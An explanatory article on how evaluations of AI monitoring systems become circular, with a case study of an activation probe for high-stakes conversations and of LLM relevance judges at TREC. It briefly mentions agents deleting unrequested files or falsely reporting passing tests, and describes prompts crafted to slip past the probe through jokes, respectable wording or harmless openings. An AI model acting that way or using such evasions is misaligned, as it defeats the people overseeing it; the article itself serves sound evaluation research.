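# Synthetic and real data for evaluating AI monitoring systems, and the problem of authors who write their own labels

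## What makes an evaluation circular

An AI monitoring system, or monitor, reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal states and flags some of them. A company may use one on a chat service to catch users who want help with a fraud or a weapon, or on its software agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line) to catch an agent that deletes files nobody asked it to touch. Many monitors are language models with written instructions. Others are probes, small classifiers that engineers train on another model's internal activations. A transcript is the record a monitor reads, either of one conversation or of one agent run. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model monitors, the monitor receives a task request and another model's answer or series of actions, and must classify that answer or series as misbehaviour or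 benign behaviour.

An evaluation is circular when its examples, its labels or its rule for selecting cases share a source with the monitor, so that shared mistakes count in the monitor's favour. Testers run the monitor on transcripts and score its output against each transcript's label. A label is somebody's judgement, and it can differ from the ground truth, which is what is actually the case. The transcripts may be real data, which come from actual use, or synthetic data, which a person or a model wrote for the test. Developers have good reason to use synthetic data, because real examples of the worst behaviour are rare. But often the same team or language model then writes the examples, decides the labels and builds the monitor. If that author is wrong about what harm looks like, the monitor and the labels will contain the same mistake, and the test will count it as a success.

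### The figures a test reports

Recall is the share of truly harmful transcripts that the monitor flags, so 90 flags on 100 harmful transcripts make a recall of 90%. Medical writers call this sensitivity, many AI papers call it the true positive rate, and *AutoMonitor-Bench* uses the miss rate, which is the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor fails to flag (10% here). The false positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor flags, so 5 flags on 1,000 harmless transcripts make a rate of 0.5%. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are truly harmful, so if an analyst opens 100 flagged transcripts and finds harm in 40, precision is 40%. The base rate is the share of all transcripts that are truly harmful, so if one transcript in 1,000 is harmful, the base rate is 0.1%.

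Precision depends on the base rate, while recall and the false positive rate do not, provided that the labels are perfect. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, stresses this condition because it often fails. If a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, about 95% of its flags are right on a test set that is half harmful, but fewer than 2% are right on traffic where one transcript in 1,000 is harmful. Many test sets are built with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. One test set in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), a study of agent monitors, has 50 cases per benchmark in which the agent's decision warranted telling the user and 50 in which it did not. The study reports true and false positive rates on this set, which is sensible because precision would mostly reflect the proportion of positive cases.

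Some monitors give a score and let the user choose the threshold. For these, testers often report the AUROC, the probability that the monitor scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The reliability of labels is usually measured by how often two labellers agree. Raw agreement overstates reliability when harm is rare, because two people who each call 95% of transcripts harmless at random will agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so this pair would score 0 and a pair in perfect agreement would score 1. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026), a review of dental AI, cites two specialists who independently read 1,717 X-rays and disagreed on 22% of the teeth, for a kappa of 0.56. Even a high kappa would not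 have proved them right, because two readers can agree about an image and both miss disease that it does not show.

### Four routes to circularity

An evaluation can be circular when the same process produces both the training examples and the test examples. Suppose a developer prompts a language model for 2,000 transcripts of agents behaving well and badly, trains a monitor on 1,600 and tests it on the other 400. No transcript appears twice, so a search for leaked test data finds nothing. But the transcripts include only the kinds of misbehaviour that one prompt produced, and all of them share one model's phrasing. A monitor that has learned the phrasing will do well on the 400. *Preference Leakage* (2025) defines a similar fault in using language models to grade other models. One model generates training data, a student model learns from the data, and a judge model scores the student. Preference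 leakage occurs when the student's score is too high because the generator and judge are related.

A shared labeller can cause a similar problem even when every transcript is real. Newman and Kohn (2020), in *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter on medical tests, discuss a contest to find breast cancer in slides of lymph nodes. Teams trained algorithms on 270 slides, and the organisers tested them on 129 others. The best algorithm reached an AUROC of 0.994, against an average of 0.810 for 11 pathologists working at a routine pace. For obvious tumours, the label was an expert pathologist's judgement. Newman and Kohn point out that if such labels contain errors, an AUROC that close to 1 means the algorithm makes nearly the same errors, as one would expect if its training labels contained them too. They still call the study an impressive proof of concept,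 but they question how much of the last few points of AUROC reflects skill at finding cancer.

Test authors also drop cases they find unclear, to avoid doubtful labels. The monitor is likely to have trouble with the same cases, so dropping them can raise its score. In medicine, Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*. They compared commercial and in-house antibody tests with a laboratory assay on 856 blood samples from one German county, then deleted the 241 samples with intermediate assay values and scored the tests again. One test gained nearly 10 percentage points of sensitivity, another gained about 7 and reached 100%, and the best test, already at 97.2%, gained 2. The inflated figures closely resembled those in the manufacturers' own documents. Einhauser and colleagues had fixed the deletion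 rule in advance and applied it only once, so they did not pick the rule to get a dramatic result.

In medicine, this is called spectrum bias. Ransohoff and Feinstein described the problem in 1978, before the phrase existed, in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, which asked why so many tests had proved worthless after early optimism. A study's subjects can be too easy to classify at either end, which Newman and Kohn call the "sickest of the sick" and the "wellest of the well". For a monitor, the equivalent is a test set of blatant bomb requests and cake recipes. Very severe cases raise sensitivity, very healthy controls lower the false positive rate, and leaving out the ambiguous middle improves both along with precision. Synthetic data can have the same narrow spectrum without any filtering, if its author imagines only glaring cases of harm.

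The fourth way an evaluation becomes circular is that the author sees the results, adjusts the monitor, and runs the same test again. The author might change the threshold, reword an instruction or retrain a probe. Any one adjustment may be a real improvement, but the author keeps whichever version scored best, and some of that score is luck. If ten versions of a monitor all have a true recall of 80% and their errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will show a recall of about 88% on average on a test set with 50 harmful transcripts. This practice is common in other fields too. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*, a review of 18 studies of a blood test for infection in newborns, found that 16 of them set their cut-offs after the results were in.

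Neuroscientists use the terms "circular analysis" and "double dipping" for using the same data to select something and then to measure it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, showed how large the effect can be. They had brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects while performing one of two judgement tasks. Using all the scans, they picked the points in one brain region that responded differently between conditions. They then split the scans into separate training and test halves and tried to identify the kind of picture and the task from the activity at those points. Accuracy was above 90% for both, compared with 50% for guessing. They got equivalent results when they ran the same procedure on random numbers. When they selected the points using separate data, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the task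 in the real scans. Accuracy for the kind of picture fell to about 75%, which was a genuine finding.

The split was clean but came too late, because the selection had already used the test half. A monitor developer makes the same mistake by filtering or tuning on a whole collection of transcripts and then setting some aside for testing. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, though they did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong.

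### A worked example

An evaluation set might contain 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor's author anticipated the kind of harm in 60 of these, such as open requests for malware, but not the kind in the other 40, such as requests split into innocent-looking pieces. The author therefore labels only the 60 as harmful. The monitor, built on the same idea of harm, flags 57 of the 60, 2 of the 40 and 9 harmless transcripts, for a total of 68.

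Measured recall is 57/60, or 95%, but true recall is 59/100, or 59%. True recall is the weighted average of 95% recall on the familiar kind and 5% on the unfamiliar kind (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5%), and the author's labels leave out the unfamiliar kind.

Suppose an equally careless labeller with no connection to the monitor also misses 40 of the 100 harmful transcripts, but at random. The remaining 60 are a random sample of the 100, so the monitor's expected recall is still 59%. The number of wrong labels is the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether they fall on transcripts that the monitor also misses.

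| | Correct labels | Author's labels | Independent labeller (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, flagged | 59 | 57 | 35.4 |
| Recall | 59% | 95% | 59% |
| Precision | 59/68 = 87% | 57/68 = 84% | 35.4/68 = 52% |
| False positive rate | 9/900 = 1.0% | 11/940 = 1.2% | 32.6/940 = 3.5% |

Circularity does not inflate every figure. The author's labels slightly understate precision, because the 2 unfamiliar harmful transcripts that the monitor caught count as false alarms. The independent labeller's precision figure is far too low, because every harmful transcript that the monitor caught and the labeller missed also counts as a false alarm. The author's labels therefore give more accurate figures for precision and the false positive rate than the independent labeller's do. However, their recall figure is off by 36 percentage points, while the independent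 labeller's expected recall is exactly right.

A published example from medicine has the same structure. In *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015) imagined judging a new typhoid test against blood culture. The new test truly detects 80% of cases, while blood culture detects only about half but, in their example, gives no false positives. If the two tests miss cases independently, the new test's measured sensitivity is still 80%. If their misses overlap as much as possible, the new test finds every case that blood culture finds, and its measured sensitivity rises to 100%. Storey and colleagues thought full independence unlikely in practice, since tests for one disease tend to detect related biological signs.

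Independent labelling errors leave measured recall undistorted only if they are all missed harmful transcripts. If the labeller also marks some harmless transcripts as harmful, the monitor will correctly leave most of them unflagged, and its measured recall will fall. The drop is large when harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts are harmful, and a labeller finds all 100 but also marks 1% of the rest as harmful, adding 99 false positives to the labels. A monitor with a true recall of 59% and a false positive rate of 1% would then have a measured recall of about 30%. This is why, as Foody writes, independent label errors commonly make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly correlated ones make it look better. In his most extreme simulation, he scored a coin toss against labels that were 30% wrong, with all the errors in cases the coin also got wrong. With equal numbers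 of positive and negative cases, the coin's measured recall works out at 80%.

Distribution shift, a difference between the examples a monitor was built on and those it later processes, is a separate problem from circularity, and real data solve only distribution shift. A monitor might have a recall of 80% on this spring's transcripts, according to competent independent labellers, and 60% in the autumn, once users have picked up new slang. The spring figure was correct for the spring, and a fresh sample with independent labels will reveal the drop. The evaluation in the worked example can be circular without any shift. The 1,000 transcripts could be a random draw from the traffic the monitor processes, and the author could draw another 1,000 next month, label them in the same way and get 95% again.

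### Incorporation bias and shared blind spots

Medical writers call it incorporation bias when a label depends on the test under study. In the strict form, the test result is part of the definition of the disease. Newman and Kohn's example is the use of two blood enzymes to test for acute pancreatitis. A common definition of pancreatitis requires two of three features, one of which is a high level of either enzyme. Newman and Kohn also count a milder form, in which the labeller only sees the test result. In a study of heart failure, two cardiologists made the diagnosis from records that included the chest X-ray, and the best clinical predictor of their diagnosis was an enlarged heart on that X-ray. For monitors, the strict form would be a rule that counts a transcript as harmful if either the monitor or a reviewer flags it. In the milder form, a reviewer would see the monitor's score before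 labelling the transcript.

Blind labelling, in which the labeller cannot see the monitor's verdict or score, removes both. It does not fix the fault in the worked example, which arose without the author ever looking at the monitor's output. Alkhattab and Bokhary distinguish the two problems. Of the 44 dental AI studies they examined, 33 used as their label a human reading of the same image that the model received, and in one they could not determine where the labels came from. They found no study in which the model's output had influenced the reader. But neither the reader nor the model can detect a lesion that does not show up in the image, and only information that the model did not have can reveal it. One commercial system had a sensitivity of 92.3% against two readers of the same X-rays. In another study, its product family had a sensitivity of 47.9% against three-dimensional scans that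 specialists read blind. The two studies also differed in size and patients, so the gap illustrates the bias but does not measure it.

Transcripts have the same limit. If an agent reports that it ran the tests and they passed, and the log doesn't show what it ran, a careful human and a good monitor may both accept the claim.

A statistician cannot recover the true figure from the circular one afterwards, either. In the worked example, the correction would need the number of unfamiliar harmful transcripts and the monitor's recall on them, and the author's labels contain neither. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several correction formulas on simulated data, and all performed poorly when the errors of test and reference were correlated. Alkhattab and Bokhary add that even the direction of the error is uncertain for any particular model, because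 a model may pick up signs that its labellers overlook. A bad result is easier to interpret. Newman and Kohn write that if a test still looks poor when the labels favour it, one can believe the result. That seems right for a monitor's recall, so an author who measures 60% on their own test set can reasonably conclude that the monitor misses many harmful transcripts.

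## A probe for high-stakes conversations, trained and tested on labels from one model

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained a probe to identify conversations in which a language model's answer could have serious consequences, such as a request for medical or investment advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training messages. The team tested the probe on texts from outside sources, most of them written by people, but GPT-4o labelled those texts too, and the team used its scores to decide which were clear enough to keep. The test texts are therefore independent of the training data, but their labels and selection still depend on GPT-4o.

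A high-stakes conversation can be harmless, as when someone asks about a drug dose, and a flag only sends it on for closer inspection. Recall here is therefore the share of high-stakes conversations that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of low-stakes conversations that it flags.

### How GPT-4o wrote and filtered the training data

The team first asked GPT-4o directly for high- and low-stakes messages. The results relied too heavily on a few telltale words, which a probe could have learned instead of the concept. The team then split the work into stages.

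GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. Each request specified the topic, the kind of people involved and the factor that made the stakes high or low. For example, one request was for a pair about the environment, with teachers and students, that differed in the risk of permanent harm. GPT-4o returned a story about a class that discovers a chemical plant dumping untreated waste into the sea, and another about a class that composts its lunch scraps. It then wrote a message for each situation. The instructions specified the tone, length, form and language (English, French, German or Hindi), and required the two messages to be as similar as their situations allowed. The dataset has about 8,000 messages.

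GPT-4o also scored each message from 1 to 10 for stakes and rated its confidence in that score on the same scale. The team dropped messages with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8, and labeled the rest low-stakes (1 to 3) or high-stakes (8 to 10).

The team trained a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a message and ignores their order, to test how well vocabulary alone predicted the labels. It was 88.9% accurate on the training data. Words such as "crisis", "safety" and "emergency" predicted high stakes, and "minor", "simple" and "whiskers" predicted low stakes. The team removed the messages with the most predictive words.

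The probe learned more than vocabulary. A similar word-based classifier that the team trained on the synthetic messages did much worse than the probe on the outside texts.

### What the probe computes

The probe reads activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta. At that layer, Llama represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 8,192 numbers. Let A be the table of these numbers for a whole conversation, with one row per token. The team's preferred design, the attention probe, learns two lists of weights, θ_q and θ_v, and computes

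score = σ( softmax(Aθ_q)ᵀ Aθ_v ).

Here Aθ_v gives each token a stakes value. The softmax turns Aθ_q into weights for the tokens that add up to 1, and σ converts the weighted average of the stakes values into a number between 0 and 1. If Llama is already running to answer the user, the probe needs about a million times less computation than a language-model monitor of similar accuracy.

### Outside texts with GPT-4o's labels

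The six outside datasets supplied 6,461 test examples. Nearly half, 2,984, came from Anthropic HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations between people and a chatbot. Another 1,513 were prompts from Aya Redteaming, which people wrote to provoke harmful answers. The rest were 734 conversations with tool-using assistants (ToolACE); 604 medical reports (MT Samples); 540 social media posts, many about mental health (Mental Health); and 86 doctor-patient conversations (MTS Dialog). ToolACE is synthetic, though other researchers made it. None of the six is a sample of ordinary traffic from a deployed assistant.

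GPT-4o labelled these texts with the same prompt it had used for the training messages. It was told to use its prior knowledge to judge whether the situation is high-stakes, and to give a reason, a score and a confidence. The prompt does not define "high-stakes", so both the training and test labels reflect GPT-4o's own interpretation of the term.

The team again dropped texts with a stakes score of 4 to 7. The paper is inconsistent about the confidence cut-off. According to the main text, the outside texts went through the same process as the training messages, which had a cut-off of 8, and one appendix section repeats that figure. Another section, on how the team built the outside test sets, gives 6. A cut-off of 6 would have let in some texts that GPT-4o was less sure about, but the middle of the stakes scale is missing either way. The team then balanced each dataset so that half its examples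 were high-stakes.

So a text that GPT-4o scored 5 is in neither the training nor the test data. Einhauser and colleagues could measure how a similar deletion affected antibody tests because they had a laboratory value for every deleted sample. To do the same here, people would have to label the texts that GPT-4o scored 4 to 7.

McKenzie and colleagues were careful about tuning. They compared designs on separate development examples for four of the datasets, and did not use Aya Redteaming or Mental Health until the final test.

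### Results on synthetic and outside texts

The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on synthetic test messages but averaged about 0.916 on the six outside datasets, so testing only on synthetic data would have made the monitor look nearly perfect.

The probe's results varied by dataset, with an AUROC of 0.95 on Anthropic HH-RLHF and 0.90 on Aya Redteaming. On Mental Health, it did worse than every language-model monitor it was compared with. McKenzie and colleagues write that they do not know why, though they did find false alarms on short posts with no context, such as "What's the schedule?" On ToolACE, the probe missed many cases in which the stakes depend on the setting. A stock price, for example, is a routine fact, but it becomes high-stakes when an agent supplies it to a firm that trades on it. The probe also gave consistently lower scores than GPT-4o did. These disagreements show that the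 probe did not copy its labeller perfectly.

With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, the probe's recall was about 43%. The best language-model monitor, Llama-3.3-70B with written instructions, reached about 55%. That monitor's mean AUROC on the six datasets is uncertain because one appendix gives 0.929 and another gives 0.970.

In a forum post, McKenzie and colleagues report that further training the probe on 32 examples of the kind of text it would have to monitor raised its mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256 examples, the mean rose above 0.97, higher than that of any of the language-model monitors, though the team did not give those monitors the same extra training. A probe trained on both the synthetic messages and the new examples beat one trained on the new examples alone, even with 256 of them, although the advantage shrank as their number grew.

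This finding is useful to anyone with a small labelling budget, but it has two possible explanations because GPT-4o also labelled the extra examples. A probe trained on 32 medical reports learns both what medical reports look like and how GPT-4o scores them. Both raise the AUROC, and only labels from another source could separate the two effects.

### Precision outside a balanced test set

When half the conversations are high-stakes, a recall of 43% and a false positive rate of 1% give a precision of about 98%. Out of 1,000 high-stakes and 1,000 low-stakes conversations, the probe flags 430 of the first group and 10 of the second, so 430 of its 440 flags are right.

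Suppose that 1% of a service's traffic is high-stakes. In 100,000 conversations, the probe would flag 430 of the 1,000 high-stakes ones and 990 of the other 99,000, so 30% of its flags would be right. If one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, that share falls to about 4%. These base rates are assumptions, and a medical advice service could have a far higher one.

Even 30% precision is probably optimistic, because the 1% false positive rate applies to conversations that GPT-4o labelled clearly low-stakes. Real traffic also contains middling conversations. If they made up 20% of traffic and the probe flagged 5% of them, it would flag 1,000 middling conversations, 790 clearly low-stakes ones and the same 430 high-stakes ones. Precision would be about 19%, if flagging a middling conversation counts as a mistake.

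McKenzie and colleagues propose the probe as a first filter, not a standalone monitor. It would have a false positive rate of 20% to 40% and use less compute than the language model that would then examine the conversations it flags. If 1% of conversations are high-stakes, fewer than 5% of the flags could be right, even with perfect recall. The filter may still be worth using, because with a false positive rate of 20%, the language model would process only about a fifth of the traffic.

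The balanced data also affected the design of the team's two-stage system, in which a language model rechecked the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median. The team treated these as the conversations on which the probe was least certain. This rule is sensible in a half-and-half dataset, where the median lies near the boundary between high and low stakes. If only 1% of conversations were high-stakes, the median conversation would be an ordinary low-stakes one. A good probe would rank most high-stakes conversations near the top, where the rule would never send them to the language model. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a deployed system would look very different, and they advise against using this rule in one.

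### What the hand check can establish

McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the evaluation data, "our probes may simply learn to replicate GPT-4o's specific interpretation" of high stakes. They respond that people who checked the labels largely agreed with them, and that the labels correlate with some dangerous behaviours that other researchers had identified independently.

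The evidence for the correlation is weak. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o score the stakes in five datasets from research on deception by language models, and compared its scores with how deceptively Llama-3.3-70B had behaved. Deception rose with the stakes in two of the datasets, showed no clear relationship in two others and fell in the fifth. They call these results very unclear. Deception also differs from high stakes, so a strong correlation would have shown that the labels were useful, but not that they were correct.

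The hand check is better evidence. The paper's main contributors scored 20 samples from each outside dataset on the same scale of 1 to 10, and two of them read every sample. They converted the scores to high or low stakes with a threshold of 5. On average, an annotator agreed with GPT-4o about 87% of the time and with the other annotator about 78%. Agreement was lowest on Aya Redteaming, where some prompts require knowledge of a particular culture. Annotators matched GPT-4o on 75% of those samples and each other on 58%.

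The figure of 20 must be per annotator, because some of the percentages cannot come from 20 samples. On MTS Dialog, for example, the two annotators agreed on 78.38%, which is 29 of 37. For four of the datasets, the published percentages and error margins are precise enough to reconstruct the likely counts:

| Dataset | Samples | Both annotators agreed with GPT-4o | Annotators split | Both disagreed with GPT-4o |
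|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTS Dialog | 37 | 27 | 8 | 2 |
| ToolACE | 39 | 30 | 8 | 1 |
| Mental Health | 39 | 33 | 6 | 0 |
| Aya Redteaming | 24 | 13 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 139 | 103 | 32 | 4 |

When the two annotators agreed, GPT-4o gave the same verdict in 103 of 107 cases. This is the paper's most direct evidence for the labels.

GPT-4o's 87% agreement with individual annotators, however, is much less impressive than it looks beside the annotators' 78% agreement with each other. McKenzie and colleagues take the comparison as a sign that GPT-4o's readings are consistent and match those of people. But whenever two annotators split on a yes-or-no question, GPT-4o must agree with one of them. A labeller that followed the annotators when they agreed and tossed a coin when they split would match an individual annotator about 89% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o did. The filter also gave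 GPT-4o an advantage, because the team had removed the texts that GPT-4o placed near the middle of the scale, while annotators had to choose yes or no even for texts they found middling.

If GPT-4o is right on most clear cases, using it to label both the training and test data cannot have inflated the probe's measured accuracy on those cases by much. For example, if 5% of the test labels are wrong, the probe's true accuracy can differ from its measured accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, even if the probe copies every one of GPT-4o's mistakes.

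Recall at a 1% false positive rate has no such protection. If 1% of the texts labelled low-stakes are really high-stakes, and the probe correctly gives them high scores, they count as false positives and use up the whole 1% allowance. The threshold then has to rise, which lowers measured recall, so label errors could also have made the 43% too low.

The check has other limits. A kind of conversation that makes up 3% of a dataset has about a 30% chance of not appearing in a sample of 40, so the check could miss it even if GPT-4o misjudged it every time. The annotators had also designed the study and chosen the concept, so they may have shared an understanding of "high-stakes" that a nurse or a fraud investigator would not. The paper does not state whether they could see GPT-4o's scores as they worked. Most importantly, they checked texts that had already passed GPT-4o's own test of clarity,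 so the check provides no evidence about the unclear texts that a deployed probe also has to score.

### When other models write the training text

A later paper, *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026), reused four of the outside datasets with their GPT-4o labels but had four other language models write the training conversations. When the prompt contained only a definition of high stakes and one example, probes trained on 590 conversations had mean AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. When the prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets, the means were 0.93 to 0.95. ToolACE was again difficult, with an average AUROC of 0.82 even under the detailed prompt.

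These figures are not directly comparable with those of McKenzie and colleagues, because Checkervarty's probes were built on a different model, Gemma-3-27B. Checkervarty also used separate examples labelled by GPT-4o to decide when to stop training, so GPT-4o still had a small role. Even so, a probe can evidently match GPT-4o's labels quite well without learning from text that GPT-4o wrote, which makes it less likely that the original probe succeeded by picking up quirks of GPT-4o's writing.

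The experiment does not test whether the labels are correct, and several language models could share a mistaken idea of what counts as high stakes. Checkervarty also trained probes on examples from the test distributions, labelled by GPT-4o, and these probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.98. GPT-4o must therefore have labelled the texts consistently enough for a probe to learn its rule, but a probe could score just as well if that rule were wrong.

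Other researchers have reused the labels as well as the texts. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on the synthetic messages and tested them on the Anthropic HH-RLHF conversations, using GPT-4o's labels for both. If GPT-4o misjudged some kind of conversation in both datasets, comparing studies that use these labels would not reveal the mistake.

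### Prompts written by hand to mislead the probe

McKenzie and colleagues also wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand. This part of the study depends least on GPT-4o, because people devised the examples and judged what the right answer was.

One prompt was a question about whether it was wrong to go through the emergency exit to collect a food delivery. The probe classified it as high-stakes, but switched to low-stakes when the team deleted the word "emergency". The team had looked for this shortcut with the bag-of-words classifier, which picked out "emergency" as one of the words in the training data, but had not fully removed it. The opposite shortcut also survived, as phrases that play down a danger, such as "minor wound", sometimes lowered the probe's score when the situation was serious.

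Other prompts concealed real stakes. Jokes sometimes lowered the score, and so did respectable language, as in a prompt that advocated "responsible money laundering". A harmless opening could also lower it, as in a prompt that asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street.

The two parts of the attention probe help explain one of these failures. In a prompt about a signal jammer, the word "jammer" had the highest stakes value, but the probe gave the most weight to "research" and "purposes". Their low values dominated the average, so the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes.

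The team chose these prompts because they were difficult, so the share that fooled the probe would be a poor estimate of its error rate on real traffic. The prompts are useful for isolating a cause. The two versions of the emergency-exit question differ by one word, and real traffic would rarely contain such a pair.

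## Search systems judged by the language model they are built on

McKenzie and colleagues could not measure how much their probe's score depended on GPT-4o, because nobody had labelled the whole test set independently. Search researchers score systems against judgements of which texts are relevant to a query. For some queries, however, both people and a language model have judged the same texts. Some of the systems use that same model to rank their results, so researchers can score them with the model's labels and with the human ones, and compare the scores.

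### Making a test collection

A test collection consists of documents, queries and labels that grade how relevant a document is to a query. The best-known collections come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises every year. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) describes one from TREC 2024. The documents were 113.5 million short passages from the web, and the 301 queries came from the logs of Microsoft's Bing search engine. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs, each consisting of one system's ranked lists of passages for the queries.

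Assessors cannot read 113 million passages for every query, so they judge only a pool of the top 20 passages from each run. The average pool had 332 passages. NIST's assessors graded each passage from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (devoted to the query and answering at least part of it). They graded the passages for 27 queries entirely by hand. UMBRELA, a program that sends GPT-4o the query, the passage and a description of the same four grades, graded passages for all 301 queries.

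The usual score for a run, NDCG, is higher when passages with high grades are near the top of the list, and equals 1 when the order is the best possible. To compare two sets of labels, researchers rank the runs under each and compute Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of runs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. If tau is 0.8, the rankings put one pair in ten in opposite orders.

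### The case for model labels

Model labels are cheap enough to cover every query, and a model applies the same instructions to every passage, while human assessors differ from one another. Microsoft has used language models alongside expert labellers at Bing since late 2022, and its researchers found that the models predicted searchers' preferences better than outside human labellers did.

At TREC 2024, the human and UMBRELA rankings of the runs had a tau of 0.89. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's labels could replace fully manual ones for comparing runs. Letting assessors revise UMBRELA's labels did not bring the rankings closer to the fully manual ones.

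The labels differed more than the rankings did. On the queries that both graded, UMBRELA gave one of the top two grades to an average of 110 passages per query, while the assessors gave one to 84. A lenient labeller can still rank systems correctly if it is equally lenient with all of them.

In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) found high agreement using the older GPT-3.5, with a tau of 0.86, but still advised against giving up human assessment. They compared model labels to crowdsourcing, which also made labels cheap before anyone knew how good they were.

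### A ceiling on measured performance

In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), Ian Soboroff of NIST, one of Upadhyay's co-authors, argues against relevance labels written by language models. Search systems already use the best language models, and a system cannot score higher than the model that wrote the labels. If developers switched to a better model, the old labels could not show the improvement.

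Suppose a labelling model is right about 90 of 100 passages, and search systems are scored by how often they agree with it. A system that copies the labelling model is also right about 90 passages but scores 100%. A better system is right about 97, and its three mistakes are on passages that the labelling model got right. It agrees with the labelling model on only 87 passages, so it scores 87% and ranks below the worse system.

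Soboroff accepts that human labels also impose a ceiling. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, respond that search systems exist to serve people, so human judgement is the proper standard. In practice, a team also can't make the NIST assessors part of its search engine, as it could with a language model that judges relevance.

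Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), who come from universities and companies, disagree about how far to trust model labels. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* they look for a middle ground, cataloguing the ways such labels can mislead and suggesting guardrails. Their broadest category is circularity, in which the evaluator's output influences the design or training of the system under test. This can happen by accident, for example through shared training data. Their guardrail is independent human labelling, and any difference between the human and model rankings also shows how large the problem is.

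In a special case, a search system ranks its results with the same procedure that is used to evaluate it. Dietz and colleagues compare evaluating such a system to defining the top ten results of BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, as the relevant ones and then finding that BM25 is perfect. They advise against using an evaluator if a system under test may contain the same procedure or a closely related one.

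Models may also favour text from their own family. The guardrail is to reserve one model family for evaluation or, better, to let several models vote and exclude any related to the system being scored. Voting cannot remove a mistake that all the models share, so Dietz and colleagues also want human judges from varied backgrounds.

They recommend checking agreement on individual labels as well as on rankings. They cite a study of conversational systems in which two sets of scores ranked the systems identically but had a correlation as low as 0.12 on individual responses.

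### Systems that use the judge to rank

Clarke's team entered TREC 2024 with a run designed to exploit UMBRELA. The team pooled the top 20 results from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had it compare the best in pairs. The run used the same model as UMBRELA but different prompts. The run ranked 5th under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the assessors'.

Another of the team's runs shows that using a language-model judge can bring a real improvement to a search system. The team re-ranked the organisers' baseline run using a language model's relevance grades. The re-ranked run placed 3rd under UMBRELA's labels, up from 7th for the baseline, and 4th under the assessors' labels, up from 9th.

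Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used the judge. They re-sorted the passages in every run by UMBRELA's grades and scored the new runs with both sets of labels. Re-sorting consistently improved the runs according to the human labels, but it made UMBRELA a worse judge of them:

| Best runs by human labels | Tau, original runs | Tau, after re-sorting by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
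| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Agreement among the top 20 systems was already poor in the original runs, and re-sorting lowered it only from 0.51 to 0.44. For the top five, the negative tau means the two rankings ordered seven of the ten pairs differently. Much of that difference could be due to chance, because only 27 queries had human labels and every run was now sorted by the same grades.

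After re-sorting, twelve systems had an NDCG above 0.95 under UMBRELA's labels, which would suggest that they had almost no room to improve. Under the human labels, the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72. Some of this gap may come from UMBRELA's general leniency, but a developer without human labels could not detect it.

### How a high average hides one bad error

Tau counts every pair of systems equally, so one badly misjudged system barely affects it. Clarke and Dietz analysed 75 systems, which form 2,775 pairs. Moving one system from 28th to 5th place reverses its order with 23 others, so tau would still be 0.98 if the labels ranked the rest perfectly. Even if the labels put the worst system first and kept the rest in the correct order, tau would be 0.95, which is higher than the 0.89 used to support replacing human labels.

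Weak systems raise the average further, because any reasonable labeller can tell them from strong ones. When Clarke and Dietz dropped the 15 lowest-ranked systems, tau fell from 0.89 to 0.84. A high tau from past competitions therefore gives little assurance about a new system that contains the judge, especially if few of the systems in those competitions contained it.

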